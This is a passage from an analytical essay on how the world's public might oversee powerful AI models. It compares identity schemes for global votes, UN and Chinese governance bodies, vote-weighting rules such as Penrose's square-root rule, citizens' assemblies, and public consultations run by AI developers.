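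Hong Kong's regulator made ten covert visits to Worldcoin's scanning sites before ordering the project to stop operating there in 2024. The Block's *Hong Kong orders Worldcoin to cease local operations* reported that the regulator objected because the project could keep data for up to ten years to train AI. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also ordered the project to stop, at least temporarily. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stores no biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone.

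Even a scrupulous operator would face a conflict between proving uniqueness and protecting privacy. To check whether someone has already enrolled, the system has to compare her with everyone who has, so it must keep a code derived from each person's eyes. Engineers can split each code among several organisations so that none holds all of it, but voters must then trust them not to pool the pieces. A leak would also be permanent. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Philippine regulator noted that people can replace a password or an ID card but not a biometric identifier.

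A world vote could instead rely on governments, which already identify most of their citizens. Estonia has let people vote online since 2005. The chip in a voter's identity card signs her encrypted ballot, and officials use the signature to check that she is on the electoral roll, then remove it before decrypting the vote. This works well in a single country where people trust the register. In a world vote, a government could invent citizens or refuse identity papers to a minority, and some people with two nationalities could vote twice. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification.

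Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government or company, checks that someone is a real person and gives her one credential. Her phone then creates a different pseudonym for each website. A site can recognise her when she returns, but it can't learn her name, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link her pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that none becomes too powerful, but a person might then get a credential from each. That would be tolerable for keeping spam off a forum, but a close vote would need either a single issuer or some way for issuers to compare their lists, which brings back the privacy problem.

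The issuer of voter IDs could also have a conflict of interest. If a global vote on an OpenAI model used World IDs, the voter list would come from a project that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded. Even if nobody tampered with the list, the losing side would have reason to doubt the result.

### People who are offline or not free

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In high-income countries 94 per cent of people used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. An online vote would mainly leave out the poor, including people like the farmer, whose savings are at risk whether or not he has a phone. Polling stations would reach more of them, but would need nearly every government to cooperate.

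Some governments would readily cooperate with a direct vote but coerce their voters. A polling booth keeps a vote secret, but an employer or a police officer can stand beside someone while she votes on her phone. World's latest product compares a live selfie with the photograph from the Orb, so it could show that the right person is voting, but not that she is voting freely. Estonia partly solves this by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote, but that helps much less when a government controls the network or can keep a voter's phone until the polls close.

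With a turnout like Facebook's, a government that made 5 million of its people vote its way could outvote the rest of the world. Regional seats like ICANN's would limit the damage to one region but make votes very unequal. Excluding countries whose elections aren't free would protect the result better, but it would deny a vote to the people least able to be heard in other ways.

### A trial vote on how a model behaves

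If these obstacles disappeared, could ordinary people vote sensibly on what an AI model should do? In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues used a grant from OpenAI to test this on a platform called Inclusive.AI. They recruited 114 US adults who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. The participants discussed GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with one another, and had 48 hours to vote on how to improve the model.

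Sharma and colleagues randomly divided them into four groups of 27 to 30. In two groups everyone had the same number of voting tokens, while in the other two a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of the tokens. In each pair, one group used quadratic voting and the other used what the paper calls weighted voting, in which people split their tokens among the options and every token counts the same. With equal tokens, this is close to giving each person one vote to divide.

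Giving more specific facts was the most popular improvement in all four groups. On average, participants gave it 33 to 43 per cent of their tokens, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for leaving the model alone. The margin was smallest under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, where more specific facts received 33 per cent and an analysis of the speakers' emotions received 31 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes. In their results, the same option always won, and the effect was clearer in people's opinions of the process. Participants with equal tokens rated the process about 0.8 points higher for political equality on a five-point scale than those with unequal tokens. But the group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens was the most satisfied on average, at 4.17 out of 5.

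The paper also states that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't establish that, because no group used one person, one vote. OpenAI had no obligation to change the model, and some participants doubted that it would. Allen and colleagues make the related criticism that Inclusive.AI used blockchain as little more than a place to vote. The trial does suggest that people can discuss a model's behaviour and form clear preferences about it. Deciding whether to release a model that can break into banks is harder, and a six-minute clip would not prepare people to make that decision.

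### Letting an AI agent vote for you

Some people would use AI to solve the turnout problem. César Hidalgo, who studies collective decisions, suggested in 2018 that each citizen could have a software agent that learned her views and voted for her on matters she had no time to study. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using Brazilians' opinions on policies from the 2022 presidential election. Their models predicted a person's choices better than the assumption that she would always side with her preferred candidate. Adding the predictions to a random sample of answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

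This is good evidence that agents could help to estimate public opinion. Letting them cast binding votes is riskier because their votes would far outnumber people's. If turnout matched Facebook's last vote, agents voting for everyone who did not vote would cast about 1,500 votes for each human vote. Most of these agents would probably run on models from a few developers. If a quirk of training changed the vote of one agent in a thousand, it would change more votes than people had cast. The developer whose model was under discussion might even have built many of the agents.

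Each agent would also need proof that it acted for a different person. Axios reports that World is already working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to show that a real human approved certain actions by an AI system. But approving an agent once is different from approving each of its votes. The woman in Lima might have told her agent that she worries about her bank without ever having thought about cheaper medicines. Her silence on medicines could also mean that she is unsure, or that she would rather leave the matter to others.

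A more limited agent could read the safety tests, explain in Spanish what was at stake for her, and suggest a vote that would count only if she confirmed it. Turnout would probably be lower than with automatic votes, and the agent could still mislead her, but she would have a chance to disagree with it. The farmer without a phone would have no agent and could not vote.

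## Can governments speak for the world's people?

Nearly everyone lives under a government, including people without phones. Governments can already do much of what collective oversight requires, such as passing laws, inspecting companies and signing treaties with one another. A world body made up of governments would not need iris scans or a global list of voters, because each country could send a delegate.

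Where elections are free, voters can also hold a government to account. The woman in Lima can vote against a Peruvian president who did nothing to protect her bank, though she can't dismiss the board of an American developer. Governments also have power over the developers they host. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the US government put a hold on Anthropic's model Fable 5, many partner countries wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Peru has no such power over an American company, so its government can protect her from a foreign model only if it has a say elsewhere.

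### A panel and a forum at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a government. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Although the panel gives nobody a say in oversight, countries with few AI experts can use it to get the same evidence as everyone else.

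Governments did decide who would sit on the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's nominees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's delegate objected to a Russian nominee who, he said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The vote does not require American developers to do anything differently.

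The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. Either way, it included far more countries than the G7 or the OECD, where richer countries had previously discussed AI among themselves.

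Companies, charities and researchers could take part, but on narrower terms than governments. They could send written comments during the six months of consultations, which drew over 1,500 submissions. They could also apply to have a senior representative speak, and a United Nations transcript shows that anyone who had signed up beforehand could make remarks in the themed sessions. The co-chairs could use those remarks in their summary. In the main debate on the first morning, governments had two hours and everyone else had one, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Nobody voted, since the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, even the governments reached only level 1, where participants advise and others decide.

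The written comments are some of the best evidence on whether governments want what other people want. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner and colleagues note. This doesn't prove that governments misrepresent their citizens, because the other groups were people and organisations that chose to write in, and a farmer, for example, might also care more about access to AI than about its safety. But an organisation run only by governments would probably have different priorities from one that included everybody who wrote in.

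The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw agreement emerging: AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills still limit which countries can develop and govern it; human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few people would object to these points, which is probably why the co-chairs were able to include them. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also pushes it towards the lowest common denominator.

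The second Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 47,000 people. They must lead talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will feed into a UN review of digital policy that September. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York.

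On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework. Governments would also have to agree on how to settle disagreements, and allAfrica's list of the framework's contents has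 no voting rule.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

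Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 3 in Europe. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 members but was not yet fully operational, and that China had just become the first member to approve the agreement.

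Some Western experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July dismissed WAICO as mostly for show. They wrongly said that it had few African participants, when 10 of its 29 original signatories were African. Their complaint that it lacked clear commitments was better founded. WAICO's priorities are to build capacity in developing countries, match those that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. None of these would give members power over the release of a dangerous model.

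Any state may join WAICO. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, but SESEC's account of the agreement gives no voting rule. A Chinese research centre estimated that the 37 members on SESEC's list have nearly half of the world's population, though UN figures suggest about 41 per cent. China has about 43 per cent of the members' combined population. If votes followed population, China and Indonesia could together outvote all the other members. If each state had one vote, China would have only one of 37, but it would still be the host and have far more computing power than any other member. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will make room for different approaches or simply spread Chinese standards.

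The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer. Some of the experts feared that the two groups would split AI governance into two camps. At least one country, Kazakhstan, has joined both.

### Votes by country, by population and by computing power

Suppose that governments met to decide whether a developer may release the stronger model. The share of the votes that each would have depends on the rule:

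| Votes follow | United States | China | India | 97 smallest UN members together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50.3% |
| Population | 4.2% | 17.6% | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| Square root of population | 2.3% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 17% |
| Computing power | about 75% | about 15% | under 10% | under 10% |

The first three rows use UN population estimates for 2023. The last uses the UN panel's figures for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, which Tanner and colleagues report.

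If each state has one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN General Assembly form a majority, though together they have only about 280 million people, fewer than the United States. Even the two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires for important questions could come from states with less than a tenth of the world's people. Small states rarely all vote together against large ones, but under this rule the passage of a resolution can still be weak evidence of what most people want.

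Weighting votes by population would give India and China about 35 per cent of the total between them, while Iceland's vote would hardly ever affect the result. India and China could not pass a proposal without other countries' support, but few proposals would succeed if both voted against.

The argument for weighting votes by computing power is that a rule is useless if the countries that host the developers ignore it. But the United States would then win every vote, and the other countries' shares, including China's 15 per cent, would never change a result. This weighting would also reward countries for building more data centres. Like giving votes to investors, it would give most power to those with the most to gain from a release, in this case the governments whose economies would benefit most.

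Computing power could still help to decide when a treaty takes effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change came into force only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, had joined. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once countries with, for example, 55 per cent of the world's computing power had joined. At present that would require the United States, because all other countries together have only about 25 per cent. The rule would stop other countries from taking on duties that the United States had refused, but it would also let the United States block the treaty by not joining.

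### The square-root rule

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed making each country's voting weight proportional to the square root of its population. This falls between giving every country an equal vote and giving votes in proportion to population. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so it would get about 61 times Iceland's weight.

The purpose is to give every person the same influence, whichever country they live in. Imagine that each country holds a referendum on the stronger model and its delegate then casts the country's whole weight for the winning side. One voter can change her country's position only if all the other voters split evenly. Suppose each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of everyone else. With *n* = 2*j* + 1 voters, the chance that the other 2*j* split evenly is

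C(2*j*, *j*) / 4ʲ ≈ √(2 / (π*n*)),

where C(2*j*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose half of them. In a country with 1 million voters, this chance is about 1 in 1,250. In a country with 100 million, it is about 1 in 12,500. The second country is a hundred times larger, but each of its voters is only ten times less likely to decide the result.

If both countries had equal weight in the world body, a voter in the larger one would have a tenth of the influence of a voter in the smaller one. If weight were proportional to population, the larger country would have a hundred times the weight, and each of its voters would have ten times the influence. Voters in both countries would have equal influence if the larger country had ten times the weight, ten being the square root of the hundredfold difference in population.

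A country's weight is not quite the same as its power, as the 75 per cent example shows, so the rule also needs a suitable majority threshold. A 2004 proposal for the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, included a formula for setting this threshold. For the UN's members, the formula gives about 55 per cent of the total weight. Poland argued for square-root voting in the EU in 2007, but the EU chose a different system.

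The main weakness of Penrose's argument is its assumption that people vote as if they were tossing coins. If 100 million people did, the winning side would typically lead by about 8,000 votes. Real referendums in large countries usually have margins of millions, because people watch the same news and follow the same parties. When a country's voters tend to lean the same way, the case for weights closer to population is stronger. Penrose's rule can still be a reasonable compromise, since it gives large countries more weight than small ones without letting two of them dominate. But it can't equalise the influence of people who have no free vote at home.

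### From the citizen to the delegate

*Democracy Report 2026*, the annual report of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 74 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. Only 7 per cent lived in liberal democracies, which have free elections as well as courts and parliaments that can restrain the government.

The share of the world's people living in autocracies depends heavily on India, which V-Dem counts as an autocracy. Our World in Data, using the same type of classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall. Counting India as a democracy would still leave about 56 per cent of the world's people in autocracies.

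Weighting votes by population would count everyone equally, but it would also give more power to governments that their people cannot remove. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, so autocratic governments would have about half the votes if every state had one, and about three quarters if votes followed population. If votes followed computing power, the United States would have most of them. V-Dem says that elections there remain stable for now, although the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy. WAICO's members include six of the eleven countries that Nord and colleagues name as examples of the least democratic in their regions, among them China, Belarus and Myanmar. The members also include Brazil and South Africa.

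An unelected government can still speak for some of its people's interests. It loses money and support if hackers empty the country's banks, so it has good reason to want the stronger model tested first. But it is a poor guide to what its people want when their interests conflict with its own, for example if the same model helps it watch dissidents. Guterres complained in Geneva that an AI experiment is under way on our societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. An unelected government is in a weak position to give that consent for its people, because it never asked for their consent to govern.

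Even a freely elected government may not speak for everyone in its country. Suppose three countries with 100 voters each are deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model. Voters in two countries favour release by 51 to 49, and voters in the third reject it by 100 to 0. The delegates approve the release by two votes to one, although 198 of the 300 voters opposed it. With many countries of equal size, a proposal could pass with the support of just over a quarter of all voters. Minorities spread across several countries can be outvoted in each of them. Tens of millions of Kurds, for example, live mostly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria and have no seat of their own at the UN. The UN panel found that models often work worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so speakers of smaller languages have a particular interest in how developers test models. A government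 that works in English or French may not notice these problems.

Some people have no delegate at all. Taiwan has about 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member. When the United States gathered its Pax Silica partners, Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

Voters also choose a government for its record on jobs and crime as well as AI, and that government may then speak through a bloc that leaves out some of its views. At Geneva, Uruguay called for AI based on international human rights law. But the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! points out. Uruguay belongs to the Group and had spoken for it when the Assembly voted on the panel.

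Until recently, many countries could not even send a delegate. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives. Guterres made a similar point when he said that 111 of the countries at Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI. That must be an exaggeration, because UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this recommendation the first widely adopted global standard on the subject.

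### The argument for equal sovereignty

Developing countries defend equal votes by appealing to the UN Charter, which treats all member states as sovereign equals regardless of population. When the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for developing countries' "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance and stressed sovereignty and equity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

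The argument for equal votes appeals to small states such as Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people and no leading developer. Weighting votes by population or computing power would give it almost no say, yet the stronger model could break into its banks as easily as into Peru's. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the November summit that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. An equal vote gives them some protection against larger countries, which would keep their money, companies and armies under any voting rule.

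A critic could reply that equality between states gives a citizen of Barbados thousands of times as much say as a citizen of India. Defenders, much like Miller, see each country, however small, as a community that should govern itself. This argument is less convincing when 97 small states decide what risks India must live with. The American delegate who opposed the UN panel also argued from sovereignty, but concluded that the UN should leave AI alone. So sovereignty can support either giving states an equal voice in common rules or refusing to have such rules.

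It also protects governments from one another rather than people from their own government. Admitting only democracies is one possible response, but it would leave about 6 billion people without a delegate and exclude China, whose developers the rules would need to cover. It seems better to admit every government and find other ways to hear their people, such as a citizens' track at the UN.

The EU chose a double majority instead of the square root. Most proposals in its Council need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. At the UN, this would mean 107 countries with about 5.3 billion people. The 97 smallest states could not pass anything by themselves, and neither could India and China. But India and China have slightly more than 35 per cent of the world's people, so together they could block any proposal. The EU prevents this by requiring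 a blocking minority to include at least four countries. Any decision that passed by a double majority would have the support of most countries and of governments responsible for most people, though the rule would not make any government more democratic.

Small states could also use their power as customers. Mottley agreed, when asked, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said that it should be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. A developer could easily afford to lose Barbados as a customer, but it would find it harder to refuse if a hundred countries insisted on the same condition. The switch would only stop Barbadians from using the model, though, and a criminal elsewhere could still use it to break into their banks.

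## Can a randomly chosen group speak for everyone?

A lottery could give people a voice that doesn't depend on their governments. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a small group at random, a method political scientists call sortition. The members get time to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, which serve as a guide to what everyone might think after the same study. Ireland held a citizens' assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The Global Assembly of 2021, on climate change, and the Global Citizens' Assembly of 2026, on food, tried to do the same for the whole world.

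### From a point on the map to a seat

The civil society groups behind the 2021 assembly wanted 100 members. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how a computer first drew 100 points on the globe, using NASA population density data to favour crowded regions. Near each point, the organisers recruited a "community host", such as a library, sports club or religious group. Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, so that nobody needed a mobile phone or a formal address to take part. This produced 675 candidates. A second lottery then picked one person for each point so that the whole group would match the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

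*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an academic evaluation, found that lockdowns, street crime and armed conflict kept many hosts from approaching strangers as planned. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some members described their hosts as friends, and others had worked with them. In such places the lottery chose among people a civil society group already knew, and those people probably differ from their neighbours in ways that no census records.

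The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, some of the places most exposed to climate change. The organisers of the 105-member 2026 assembly adjusted the lottery to give threatened regions slightly more than their share of seats, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026).

### What a hundred people can represent

Even a perfect lottery for 100 seats would leave out most countries and many opinions. If a group makes up a share *p* of the world's population and the lottery fills *n* seats independently, the chance that nobody from the group gets a seat is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A country of 5 million people has about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, so its chance of getting at least one of 100 seats is 1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰, or about 6 per cent. If 1 per cent of people, more than 80 million, share a view, the chance that none of the 100 members holds it is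 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

Chance also affects how many members hold a common view. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half the world wants to release the stronger model, this margin is about 10 points, so anywhere from 40 to 60 of the 100 members might want to release it. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope to hold one with 1,000 members, which would be much more accurate:

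| | 100 seats | 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a country of 5 million has a seat | 6% | 45% |
| Chance that a view held by 1% of people is absent | 37% | 0.004% |
| Margin of error for a view held by 50% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Chance of a majority against a view held by 55% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

In 2021, China and India got 18 seats each and the United States got 5. Only 49 countries and territories had a member. Singapore had one, but Peru had none, and neither did Mexico or Japan, which each have about 125 million people. Missing out was bad luck for Mexico and Japan but not very surprising, since a country with 1.6 per cent of the world's population has a 20 per cent chance of getting no seats. Even India's 18 members would give only a rough idea of what Indians think, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

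The margin of error matters less when members mostly agree. If 85 per cent of 105 members support a proposal, the margin is about 7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to have produced the majority. It is a more serious problem if some kinds of people are missing from the group, because members can't weigh arguments that only those people would have made.

Balancing the sample can reduce some of these errors. Suppose that half the world uses AI, and that 80 per cent of users and 20 per cent of non-users want to release the stronger model. If the organisers reserve 50 seats for each group, the margin of error falls from 10 points to 8. Some error remains because chance still determines which users and non-users get the seats. Balancing also can't give every small country a seat when there are only 100, or correct for traits that nobody measures, such as willingness to spend 68 hours on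 video calls.

In 2021, the members matched the world's population fairly well on the traits the organisers had chosen to balance. Half were women, and 60 per cent thought climate change was a global crisis, compared with 59 per cent of people worldwide. The match was weaker on education. Among members, 21 per cent had left school at 20 or later, compared with 16 per cent worldwide.

### Sixty-eight hours in thirteen languages

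Members met online from October to December 2021. They learned about climate change from a booklet and recorded talks, and discussed it in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. On Saturdays they all met together. They wrote a declaration and approved each clause by majority vote. Some of them presented a first version on November 1 at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Members then watched the negotiations and approved a final text in December. Global Assembly (2022) reports that 98 of the 99 people who took part stayed to the end.

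Language was harder to manage. Members spoke at least 13 languages and 64 per cent needed a translator, while the facilitators worked from English scripts. Curato and colleagues found that translators often reduced a long story to one sentence. One member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed a translator giving opinions that the woman beside him had not expressed. Members who spoke English seemed more confident and seemed to dominate the discussion. A member's influence therefore depended partly on a translator who had not been chosen by lottery.

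Every member received $600, or about $9 for each hour of meetings. Some had to travel to get a working internet connection. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to join her host and translator, then rode back for her night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

Stipends for 100 people would cost only $60,000, but the assembly also needed hosts, translators and facilitators worldwide. The Scottish Government contributed £100,000, according to Scottish Financial News' *Scottish Government allocates £100,000 to support the Global Climate Assembly*. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* puts the cost of a national assembly at £938,000, even though the pandemic limited it to four in-person meetings. A global assembly on AI that met in person would cost much more, but a leading developer or a few governments could easily afford it.

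### Who frames the question

In the 2021 assembly, a committee of experts rather than the members chose the question, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The committee also supervised the booklet and selected the speakers. The talks were recorded, so members had little chance to challenge them. Some members came to see the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates.

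This may help explain the evaluation's most worrying result. A third of the members had said before the assembly that they did not think climate change was a global crisis, and the organisers had included them on purpose. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial and hardly any fundamental criticism of capitalism in the group discussions they examined. They also noted that the expert committee had given low priority to "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. Choosing members with a balance of views did not produce the same balance in the discussions, perhaps because the evidence persuaded the doubters, or perhaps because they kept quiet.

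An assembly on the stronger model would be at least as sensitive to framing. If the organisers asked how to release it safely, members might never discuss whether to release it at all. If all the speakers worked for developers, or all of them expected a catastrophe, choosing members by lottery would make a conclusion that the organisers had largely prepared seem more credible. The 2026 assembly did a little better on framing by asking what changes "if any" people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food. Organisers could go further by letting opponents choose some speakers and members call their own.

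### What happened to the recommendations

The 2021 declaration had little effect on governments. Secretary-General Guterres endorsed the assembly, and its representatives spoke at five events in the part of the Glasgow summit reserved for accredited visitors. But Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise the assembly and so had no reason to understate its influence, concede in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that its effect on institutions was probably limited.

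No government or UN body had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to it. The assembly was asked a broad question and so gave broad answers, such as that governments should enforce the Paris Agreement. Members also had not finished their text when the negotiations began. The assembly had more effect on its own members. The share who felt they had a great deal of influence on the climate crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points, although watching the summit made members more pessimistic.

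The food assembly was better connected to governments because it was part of an effort by Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit, to create a citizens' track. It met online for 14 three-hour sessions between January 17 and March 14, 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* says the members came from 60 countries and territories.

Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), an article by one of the organisers, reports that each of the 22 recommendations had at least 85 per cent support. One would make at least three quarters of farm subsidies reward sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from livestock farming communities. This suggests that ordinary people can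 agree on measures that cost some of them money. But governments have no duty to adopt the recommendations, and participants who vote to cut subsidies don't have to answer to farmers at the next election.

### What developers have asked the public

The same organisers had planned to turn to AI by now. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, announced that the Global Citizens' Assembly would start deliberating on it in early 2026. The assembly that met then discussed food instead. Most large consultations on AI have come from developers:

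| Consultation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should act for users |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for training a model |
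| OpenAI, 2023 | Trials by ten teams | Ways to gather public input |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How its models should behave |

In every case, the company made the final decision. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab planned a 2025 forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. These companies would also be free to ignore the results.

Meta's Community Forums use deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the 2023 forum on chatbots, which the lab ran with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, a research company. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should offer people "proactive, personalized experiences",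 according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. This question assumes that agents should offer such experiences.

About 60 per cent of the participants in 2023 had already used ChatGPT. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious, and were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The two groups' views were usually closer together after the discussions. They may have learned from each other, or simply responded to the same briefing. Given their initial differences, consulting only users would probably produce a more permissive answer than the public would give.

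Meta says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) that it publishes the results of its forums so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit. Publication also lets outsiders compare the public's advice with the company's products. But Meta chose the topics, and it did not ask any forum whether it should release a model.

Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, used public input to train a model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded the popular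 statements as principles and trained a research model on them. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own.

The researchers then compared this model with one trained on the company's constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence of public control, because Anthropic decided how to turn the statements into principles and which of them to keep. Ovadya and colleagues note that one clause, on respect for disability rights, was used to train a model that the company released.

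Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, regrets that this approach did not continue. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she points out that Anthropic's new constitution, published in January 2026, was written by a small internal team with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each team $100,000. It funded Inclusive.AI, the trial in which 114 Americans voted on how to improve GPT-4. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that the programme never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach would allow. In 2025 OpenAI asked participants to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then adopted some of the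 changes the comparison suggested, put off others and rejected the rest.

### A citizens' track and a plan in three stages

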